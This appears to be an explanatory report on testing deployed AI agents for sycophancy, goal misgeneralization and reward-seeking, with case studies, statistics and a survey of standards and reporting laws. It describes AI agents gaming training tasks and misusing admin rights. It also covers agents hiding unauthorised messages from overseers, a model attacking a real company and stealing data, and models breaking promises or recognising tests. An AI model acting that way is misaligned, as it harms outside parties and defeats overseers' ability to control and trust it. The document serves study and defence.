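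The trial was weak evidence because users would probably approve of a model whether it was better or just more flattering. The testers' impressions were vague, but they pointed to something the numbers did not measure.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring and user feedback had made the problem clear, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The recovery was quick, but a company with a few hundred users could not count on such a clear signal in one weekend.

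OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates. It did not publish a score at which sycophancy would stop a release, so outsiders cannot check whether it applies the rule.

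### Changing only the opinion

The control to add is a test that repeats each question, changing only the user's stated opinion, and counts how many answers change. For example, the shop could write 200 product questions with known answers, such as whether a certain keyboard is waterproof, and ask its support agent each one under the three conditions that *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses.

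| What the customer adds to the question | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 |
| "I think", followed by the right answer | 178 |
| "I think", followed by a wrong answer | 136 |

When the customer suggests a wrong answer, the agent gives up 24 of its 160 right answers, or 15%. If half of all customers suggest the right answer and half a wrong one, its overall accuracy is 78.5%, just below the 80% when nobody offers an opinion. A shop that tracked only overall accuracy would probably miss the problem.

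Some answers change by chance, so the shop should ask the 160 questions again with no opinion added. If two answers change, the customer's opinion accounts for about 22 of the original 24 changes, or 14% of the 160 answers.

Many important questions have no answer key, but a test can still check whether the assistant's advice changes with the user's opinion. To test advice on the price list, the shop owner could submit the same costs twice, sounding confident once and worried once. A reviewer who sees only the recommendations then records whether each one favours the list. The tone may be kinder to the worried owner, but the recommendation should be the same.

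The choice of questions and wording affects the result. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the answer options swap places, which removes many lucky guesses. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually fix the number of turns and the wording of the user's challenge, although both can affect the score. A company should use several wordings, preferably taken from its own customers' messages.

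### Current models under pressure

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show how much the wording of a user's disagreement affects whether models change their verdicts. They asked 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge whether the narrators of 240 short stories had acted wrongly. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or mildly disputed the verdict without offering another. For four models, the table shows how many percentage points each message added to the share of changed verdicts, compared with asking again without the message.

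| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5's verdicts did not shift when the user stated an opposing opinion, so sycophancy of this kind is avoidable. Across the models, the ranking on one kind of message barely predicted the ranking on the other. The effects were almost 40 points larger on stories where a model's verdicts were closely divided than on stories where they always agreed. People often ask for advice on close decisions, so a test of easy questions will understate the problem.

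The best recent evidence from a work setting is fairly reassuring. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine current models on estimating account balances for an auditor. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, the audit team expected $1.95 million, and the documents supported $1.4 million. Someone then told the model, without evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low.

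No model lowered its estimate significantly when the client's finance chief wanted a lower figure, but two open-weight models did when the partner in charge of the audit wanted one. When models changed their estimates to suit someone, they mostly moved to a higher, more cautious figure, and mostly for colleagues inside the audit firm. A test that checked only for favours to the client would miss those changes. When the partner or the finance chief also hinted at a promotion or a job for the auditor, most models referred the matter to someone more senior.

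Results from other work settings are more concerning. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) asked two open-source models to look for signs of poor design in code. When told the code was clean, the models changed up to 72% of their verdicts. Making them list the evidence first cut this to as little as 12%. However, the misleading prompts also included an instruction to answer "none", so the models may have changed some verdicts to follow that instruction.

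*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested the advice that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave on unruptured brain aneurysms. When patients wrote anxiously, most of the recommendations that changed moved away from the specialists' consensus. By contrast, *The Price of Agreement* (2026) found only low to modest drops in performance when users of financial agents disputed correct answers. A company should therefore test the decisions it plans to delegate, taking into account who will put pressure on the agent.

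### Justified changes of mind

An agent that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test with wrong opinions, but it would be useless to a customer who had evidence that it was wrong. If the agent says a keyboard is waterproof and the customer replies that the label on hers reads "keep dry", the agent should reconsider. The shop therefore needs a second set of questions in which the customer gives a good reason, and it should count how often the agent changes its answer. An agent that does well on both sets changes its answer when the customer gives a good reason, but not when she merely disagrees.

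Huang and Zhang found that two models responded in clearly different ways to challenges on arithmetic problems. Under most of the polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation in writing in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% when nobody challenged it. Most replies with written working ended with the right answer. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, and 98% of its replies without written working changed the answer. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's switches to wrong answers, so testers should report changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

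Even a change from wrong to right can be sycophantic. In the shop's test, the agent got 18 more questions right when customers suggested the right answer. An agent that just copied its customers would improve too, so the shop can conclude little from this result until it compares it with the agent's response to wrong suggestions.

### Long conversations and stored memory

A test in an empty chat may understate how sycophantic an assistant is with a returning user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that invite unwarranted agreement, each from an invented user, and tested 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different user made little difference.

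A long personal conversation without a profile raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation came from a different invented user. A long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate slightly, so length alone does not explain the increase. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement* also found higher rates when users expressed their opinion over several rounds.

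Varying only the user's opinion is hard in a long conversation, because changing it in the second message also changes the assistant's next reply and then the user's response. By the twentieth message, the two versions of the conversation may differ in many ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same prewritten conversation and scoring only the final reply. This makes the comparison fair, but it cannot show whether a model would have corrected the user earlier.

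*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested tools that store facts from past conversations for an assistant to use. With one of them, Zep, the sycophancy rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% if the assistant had challenged the user's mistake in the earlier conversation. Correct stored information also helped the models fix 72% to 87% of their wrong answers on moral questions and 38% to 43% on science questions.

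Access control helps here. If the support agent cannot open a customer's stored opinions when she asks a factual question, it cannot fit its answer to them. The shop could still let the agent read her order history, which the agent may need to answer correctly. But she may state her opinion in the message, so the shop still needs the opinion test. It should run the test with realistic profiles and histories as well as in an empty chat.

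### Release thresholds and repeat tests

The shop should decide what result would block a release before it sees the scores, since a team that wants to launch can find reasons to excuse a bad result. Suppose it accepts an agent that gives up at most 5% of its right answers when customers suggest wrong ones. In a test of 160 questions, 5% is eight answers, but an agent with a true rate somewhat above 5% could easily give up eight or fewer by luck. If the shop allows only three changed answers, an agent with a true rate of 5% has about a 4% chance of passing. The stricter limit will also reject some good agents, but testing more questions can reduce that problem.

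The right limit depends on how much harm a sycophantic answer could do. A shop might accept 5% for questions about keyboards, but a clinic should accept far less for advice on surgery. Both should also require the agent to change its answer when the user gives good evidence, because otherwise a supplier could pass the test with an agent that never changes its answer.

A pass applies only to the model version tested. On Huang and Zhang's stories, Claude Sonnet 5 is less likely than Sonnet 4.6 to change its verdict when users merely dispute it, but much more likely to do so when they state an opposing opinion. Later stages of training can also increase one kind of sycophancy while reducing the other. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that between the example-conversation stage and the final version of Tülu 3, an open model, agreement with users' opinions rose by 8.7 points, while the tendency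 to abandon correct answers when challenged fell by 5.2 points.

The shop should therefore repeat the whole test after any change to the model, the agent's instructions or its memory, using the same questions and wording so that the scores are comparable. It should also add some new questions each time, in case the supplier has trained on the old ones. A short weekly test is also sensible when a supplier can change the model without notice. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year and did not announce the April one in advance.

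Suppliers' safety documents may not cover sycophancy. In its pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) put sycophancy "out of scope", along with writing code that merely passes the tests. That was reasonable for a report about catastrophic harm from a model's own actions. But a buyer who took its conclusion of "very low" risk as a general verdict on alignment would still not know whether the model tells shop owners what they want to hear.

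## Goal misgeneralization, and tests outside training conditions

A sycophancy test works because the tester knows to vary the user's stated opinion. Changing the right condition also exposes an agent that has learned the wrong goal, but the tester first has to work out which condition to change.

### How two goals can fit the same training

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent trained to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, so the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still cleared the obstacles skilfully, but it was pursuing the wrong goal.

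Training shapes an agent only through the reward. On every training level, an agent seeking the coin would have earned the same reward as one seeking the right-hand end. The reward therefore gave no advantage to seeking the coin, and more levels of the same kind would not have helped. Running right was probably easier to learn, because it doesn't require recognising a coin.

The same thing can happen outside games. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Recognising the hospital helps predict pneumonia as long as some hospitals see far more of it than others.

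The two support agents that learned different rules for closing tickets have the same problem. In their training, customers stopped replying only once their issues were solved, so the agents encountered only the first two of these four situations.

| Problem solved? | Customer still writing? | Agent that closes solved tickets | Agent that closes silent tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Closes | Closes |
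| No | Yes | Keeps open | Keeps open |
| No | No, because a mail fault loses her replies | Keeps open | Closes |
| Yes | Yes, to say thank you | Closes | Keeps open |

A practical way to find tests is to list the combinations that training left out. The thank-you message is easier to think of than the mail fault, and it distinguishes the two agents just as well.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) subtitled their paper on goal misgeneralization *Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals*. CoinRun's reward was correct, unlike the shop's count of closed tickets, because the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. The shop can fix its problem by writing a better score, but fixing CoinRun's required changing the levels. Both papers are now old, and the CoinRun agent was tiny by today's standards. In large language models, researchers worry about a mistaken goal that is much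 harder to separate from the intended one.

### Pleasing the grader

During training, a program called a grader scores what the model does. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model that tries to get a high score a reward-seeker. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that tries to do what they want.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could fake its test results but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. This model is seeking reward without hacking it, but it would fake the results if it thought the grader wouldn't notice.

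Telling a model in the prompt what its grader rewards is a poor way to test for this, because some models recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised it and submitted the code that users were said to prefer. To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only each party's preferences, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

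Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only by using a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, which included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
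|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's by about 68. Before it read the documents, the late version broke the promise about 87% of the time. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model was honest, when it behaved honestly mainly because it expected a reward for doing so.

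The researchers also used harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, to compare the influence of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Across 14 coding tests and four stages of the training run, the grader's influence on the model grew relative to each of the other three, while their influence relative to one another changed much less. This makes it less likely that the grader's influence grew only because later versions were better at absorbing documents.

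Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but on three of the four tests it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. They then applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

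The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family on fairly short tasks, and released models also get safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their method working, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it is unclear how often it does.

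### How a goal spreads without a reward of its own

CoinRun's designers never rewarded running right as such. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that spread in this way, using an equation that George Price devised in 1970 for natural selection. In its simplest form, for a trait that an attempt either has or lacks:

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

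Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. Suppose 40% of a support agent's practice attempts follow the rule "close silent tickets", and these earn 0.7 points on average while the others earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.58 and the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048. If an attempt's weight in the next round is proportional to its reward, as in the billing example, the rule's share rises by 0.048 / 0.58, or about 8 percentage points, to 48%. The calculation doesn't depend on why those attempts did better, so the rule would spread even if the extra points came entirely from solving problems.

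*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026), with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* also suggests that, with enough variety, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it was very rare at first.

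This complicates the obvious remedy for CoinRun, which is to vary the coin's position during training. Doing so penalises an agent that only runs right, but not one that does whatever the grader rewards, because that strategy works on every level. The framework also predicts only tendencies and doesn't specify how much variety is safe. A developer has to name a trait before measuring how it spreads, so the framework won't help with a trait nobody has thought of.

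### Which failure happened at OpenAI?

OpenAI reviewed the training behind the Hugging Face incident and found behaviour that fits both failures. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. It found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and was also rewarded. Both are specification gaming, because training rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs.

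The agents' messages to one another are harder to classify. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and share information through an approved collaboration tool, and rewards them for doing this well. In rare cases during training, agents left messages for each other in shared systems when the tool was switched off. OpenAI believes this behavior came from training with the tool. If so, it began as goal misgeneralization, because the reward for using the tool was correct but the agents learned to collaborate wherever they could instead of only where they were allowed.

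Training then rewarded some of the unapproved messages, so from that point the behaviour was also gaming. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The two causes need different repairs. OpenAI can stop rewarding gaming by fixing the tasks that allow it. To correct the misgeneralized habit, it also needs tasks where collaborating is possible but wrong. Its plan includes both, with more training on how agents should treat messages from unverified channels. The explanation is still uncertain, because OpenAI searched old reasoning for these patterns after it knew what had happened. Training a similar model without the collaboration tool would test the explanation more directly.

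Anthropic found no single root cause for this behaviour. Many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is usually right. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards this conclusion whenever they are unsure, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet. That would be much like an agent running right because the coin had always been there. But on certain computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts as simulated in 0.65% of attempts early in training and 0.14% late in training, so reward doesn't seem to have driven the habit.

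Anthropic now regrets one decision it made in training Mythos 5. It had built some training tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Most training tasks reward "finish the task" and "finish the task within its limits" equally, but these tasks distinguish between the two. Anthropic trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but within the usual variation between runs, and Anthropic chose it. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

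### Tests in changed conditions

A test reveals most about an agent's goal when it changes one condition at a time. Anthropic ran this kind of test after Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, having assumed it was allowed to. Anthropic reran the model from points in the attack and changed what the model saw.

| Change | Reruns in which the model still engaged with the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
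| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real did not clearly change the model's behavior, but evidence that access was forbidden changed it a lot. A developer could respond by training the model to check for permission. Testing only with more realistic targets would have led the developer to conclude, wrongly, that nothing could stop the model.

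The timing of an instruction also affects whether a model follows it. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. A short test with the rules at the end would therefore overestimate how well the model follows them in a long job. The shop should test its support agent on the twentieth message of a conversation as well as the first.

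Anthropic also built new simulations based on the year's incidents. An AI auditor controlled the surroundings and responded to what the model did.

| Behaviour in the simulation | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise with no permitted solution | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the test environment during other technical work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
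| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included deceiving a person, faking an identity and breaking into an outsider's system. The zeros in the last row have some meaning because a model can fail that test. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to game its tasks attacked in 38% of runs.

The newer models did clearly better than Mythos 5 in the first two simulations. But the percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the hacking exercise, models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment or the people in it were fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

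### Audits and internal activations

Anthropic built those simulations after the incidents. Its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved within its limits.

An audit is supposed to find problems that nobody has written a test for. Anthropic's AI auditor can play the people and systems around the model, and change its approach depending on what the model does. This tests more situations than a fixed list of questions, but somebody still has to choose the starting scenario. Anthropic is now adding impossible tasks, runs of thousands of turns and groups of agents. OpenAI plans to audit for unfamiliar failures and to evaluate models it uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

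Developers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Højmark and colleagues describe two results from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training attempts, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, activation patterns differed between tasks that were easier to game and tasks that were harder to game. When researchers suppressed the pattern for the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

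The Fable 5 experiment is the stronger evidence because it shows that the pattern affected what the model did. But a pattern related to graders does not establish that pleasing them is the model's main goal. Other readings are weaker. Anthropic examined 210 answers in which its internal research model said it would not proceed against a real target but carried on with its task anyway. Anthropic's tools found a stable sign of rationalisation in only 10 of them.

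A company that uses a model through a supplier's online service normally can't access the model's activations. It can ask what the supplier examined and found, and it can run its own tests under changed conditions.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

The formula for how many results to review also works in reverse. If the support agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is:

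*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 3,000 clean tests, the limit is about 0.1%. At 10,000 tickets a month, the agent could still fail ten customers a month.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose mail faults affect 1% of the shop's tickets over a year, and the agent wrongly closes 80% of those. It then fails on 0.8% of all tickets, eight times the limit, even though it passed 3,000 tests in which the mail worked. Five test tickets with a mail fault would have been far more useful here than thousands of extra tests with working mail, because the agent would have had only about a one in 3,000 chance of handling all five correctly.

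The tests must also be independent. If the shop writes 60 situations and runs each 50 times, it has 3,000 results. But an agent that always reacts the same way to a given situation has passed only 60 independent tests, which puts the limit near 5%. The shop should report the number of different situations as well as the number of runs.

### Models that recognise tests

All pre-release tests share one condition, which is that the model is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is checking can pass them, just as the CoinRun agent did well on its training levels without having learned the intended goal. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

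Suppose the support agent recognises 90% of the shop's 3,000 tests and behaves well in all of those whatever its real goal. Only the other 300 tests then provide information, so if the agent passes every test, the shop can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1%, instead of 0.1%. The shop usually won't know which 300 they were, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

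Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In Anthropic's hacking simulation, the models did harm when they believed nothing was real, so some of them might behave better in a situation they took seriously. A tester who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether to adjust its score up or down.

More realistic tests help. The shop can use old customer messages with the names changed, keep the usual instructions and tools, and avoid obvious traps. Højmark and colleagues got around the problem differently, by changing a model's beliefs through training, but they expect that more capable models may notice the change and hide their preferences.

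### Can tests before release find these failures?

A sceptic could argue that no evaluation before release can find goal misgeneralization, because the failure appears only in new conditions and a test uses conditions that somebody has already imagined. The proofs by Friedl and colleagues and by Santos-Grueiro seem to support this, as does the failure of Anthropic's audits.

This is wrong as a general claim. The proofs apply only to tests on which the competing goals produce the same behaviour, so they don't cover even a single level with the coin moved. Mythos 5 behaved harmfully in 82% of its runs in Anthropic's hacking simulation, so a similar simulation before release would almost certainly have found the behaviour in the first few runs, but nobody had thought to run one. OpenAI also had early evidence. In June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, the evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol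 ahead of its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The test showed the model's habit of looking for forbidden shortcuts, though it did not predict an attack on another company.

Testing cannot rule these failures out, because no list of test conditions is complete and a model that can reliably tell tests from real work could pass every test. Anthropic expects audits to become harder as models improve, and it no longer relies on them alone.

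Gradual release limits the damage from failures the tests miss. The shop could start by having the agent draft replies for staff to send, then let it handle 5% of tickets (500 a month) by itself. If it wrongly closes one ticket in a hundred, about five customers go without help in the first month, instead of the 100 who would if it handled every ticket. Staff need to read the conversations during this period instead of relying on ratings and complaints.

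A trial also covers only the conditions that arise while it runs. A mail fault that occurs once a year has about a one in twelve chance of falling in a particular month. The shop should therefore simulate the fault during the trial by blocking incoming replies on a few test accounts, then check whether the agent closes their tickets.

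## Owners, standards and reporting duties for the added controls

Simulating a mail fault requires an engineer who can block incoming replies on test accounts, and withdrawing the support agent from customers after a bad result requires someone with authority over the support desk. The privacy officer who wrote the shop's DPIA probably has neither the access nor the authority.

### Who should run the checks

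Troester-Falk sorts the AI work that reaches privacy teams into four groups: keep, learn, redirect and buy. Her example of "learn" is a request to delete personal data. A privacy team already knows how to find the data and the suppliers that hold it. But if a supplier trained a model on the data, deletion may mean retraining the model, and the team has to know enough to ask about that. Under "redirect", privacy staff might require bias tests, while data scientists choose the measures and run the tests. Under "buy", privacy staff help write the requirements for a tool or an outside audit and judge whether the supplier's answers are credible.

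She doesn't discuss tests for alignment failures, but the shop could divide them up in the same way.

| Added check | Privacy team keeps or learns | Redirect to | Possible purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of closed tickets | Makes the review a condition of launch in the DPIA | Experienced support staff | Software that picks tickets at random |
| Comparison of the agent's reports with records | Decides which records the checker may open | Finance and security, which hold the records | A program that checks claims |
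| Reasoning monitor | Learns what private information reasoning can contain, and limits how long the shop keeps it | Security, which has staff on call | The monitor |
| Test that changes only the customer's opinion | Learns which questions could harm a customer if the agent flatters her | Product staff, who know the right answers | Software that runs the test |
| Tests in changed conditions | Asks which conditions nobody has tested | Engineers, who can simulate faults | Outside testers |

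The shop can buy the software for an opinion test, but its own staff have to write the questions, because they know which keyboards are waterproof and how customers phrase their doubts. The manager who benefits from an early launch shouldn't choose the tickets for review or set the pass mark. Troester-Falk also advises writing each handover into the organisation's governance documents, since verbal delegations are usually lost when staff change.

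A small company with no team to take on the work should give the agent less to do. If nobody has six hours to read 72 tickets, the agent should draft replies for staff to send.

### What a customer has to ask the developer

A developer can stop rewarding gaming in training, examine a model's activations and read all of its reasoning, but the shop can't. The shop may not deal directly with the developer, because many shops would buy a finished support agent from a software company that pays for access to the model.

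But the shop knows things the developer doesn't, such as what its refund policy is for, whether the headphones were broken and how often its mail fails, so neither can do all the testing alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents. The document, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes responsibility as spread across developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud companies and open-source projects, none of which can ensure reliability by itself.

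Before signing a contract, the shop should ask its supplier:

- which version of the model runs the agent, and how much notice the shop will get before it changes
- how the model did on tests for gaming, false reports and sycophancy, and under what conditions
- whether training rewarded or punished the model's written reasoning, and whether the shop can read that reasoning
- whether the supplier will tell customers about incidents elsewhere that involve the same model
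- whether the shop can still run the old version after an incident, to investigate it

A small shop has little bargaining power, so a supplier may refuse to answer its questions. The shop can still test the agent and give it fewer permissions when the supplier's answers are poor.

Governments have started to address what developers should disclose. In January, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked which documents from model developers would help the companies that build agents on their models, and whether some disclosures could create new vulnerabilities. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must already document certain information and provide it to the authorities or to companies that build on their models. Those companies can report suspected violations through a dedicated channel, according to the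 European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A shop that buys a finished agent is one step further from the developer, so it depends on what its supplier passes on.

### How far standards recognise the gap

NIST's request divides the new security risks of agents into three kinds: attacks, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example through specification gaming or the pursuit of misaligned objectives. Security teams can therefore cite a US government document when they argue that an agent may be dangerous without an attacker.

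The three aims still limit which harms count. An agent that deletes another team's file to free up storage harms availability, and one that rewrites failing tests arguably harms integrity. Praising a loss-making price list harms none of the three, and neither does the pairing refund unless the agent also enters a false fault in the customer's record. The request also leaves out chatbots that do not act autonomously, though they can flatter users as well as agents can.

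NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt its SP 800-53 security controls to particular kinds of AI system. On 20 October it renamed the project because an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the overlays still focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but in October the project page had only a concept paper and an outline for predictive systems.

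Security guidance cannot cover every kind of bad advice an AI system might give, and an organisation might mistake the overlays for a complete AI programme. CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), a reply to NIST's request, argues that organisations using agents must extend trust "beyond a system's execution to its judgment", and that the field lacks mature frameworks for this.

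OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, comes closer to covering alignment failures. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes its tenth risk, rogue agents, as covering misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The ninth covers agents whose confident explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions. *OWASP ASI10*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists reward hacking and hidden objectives among the patterns of a rogue agent. A security team that already uses OWASP's lists therefore has a category for specification gaming and deception, but none of the ten risks is specifically about sycophancy.

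ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers more than security. An organisation that follows it must assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, monitor how well its controls work and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. But the organisation chooses its own tests and pass marks. A supplier's certificate is therefore evidence of an orderly process, and the shop would still have to ask whether that process included an opinion test.

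The Singapore document has ten principles for managing agents. Inherited controls largely cover the first three, which are least privilege, traceable identity and auditability. Later principles, such as validated deployment and monitoring during operation, could include the added tests. The document also lists sycophancy as a research priority for mental health and consumer protection. Casper and Mindermann present the main report as a research agenda rather than a policy document, so companies cannot comply with it as they would with a law.

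### When the law requires a report

The GDPR requires a controller to report a personal data breach to the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Claude Opus 4.7's theft of user data from a real company would probably count as a breach if the GDPR applied to that company, but the false police tip and a month of gamed refunds would not.

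Reporting duties under newer AI laws don't depend on whether personal data is involved, but they mostly apply only when the harm is severe. They fall on developers or suppliers, not on customers such as the shop.

**California.** Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers developers of the most advanced models. An analysis for the California Assembly lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or stealing them, with death or injury as a result
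- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour

SB 53 is unusual because its deception category doesn't require an injury. But the category applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for catastrophic harm at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so an agent that lies about reading forty invoices falls far short of it.

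Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the public can also file reports through the state's portal, and large developers must use it to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

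In SB 53's first big test, California said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to extend it to models in training or evaluation. The change would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. This fits the Hugging Face intrusion well, but it is another security definition. It would miss the false police tip, for which the model didn't need confidential information or bypass any security controls.

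New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) calls for California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

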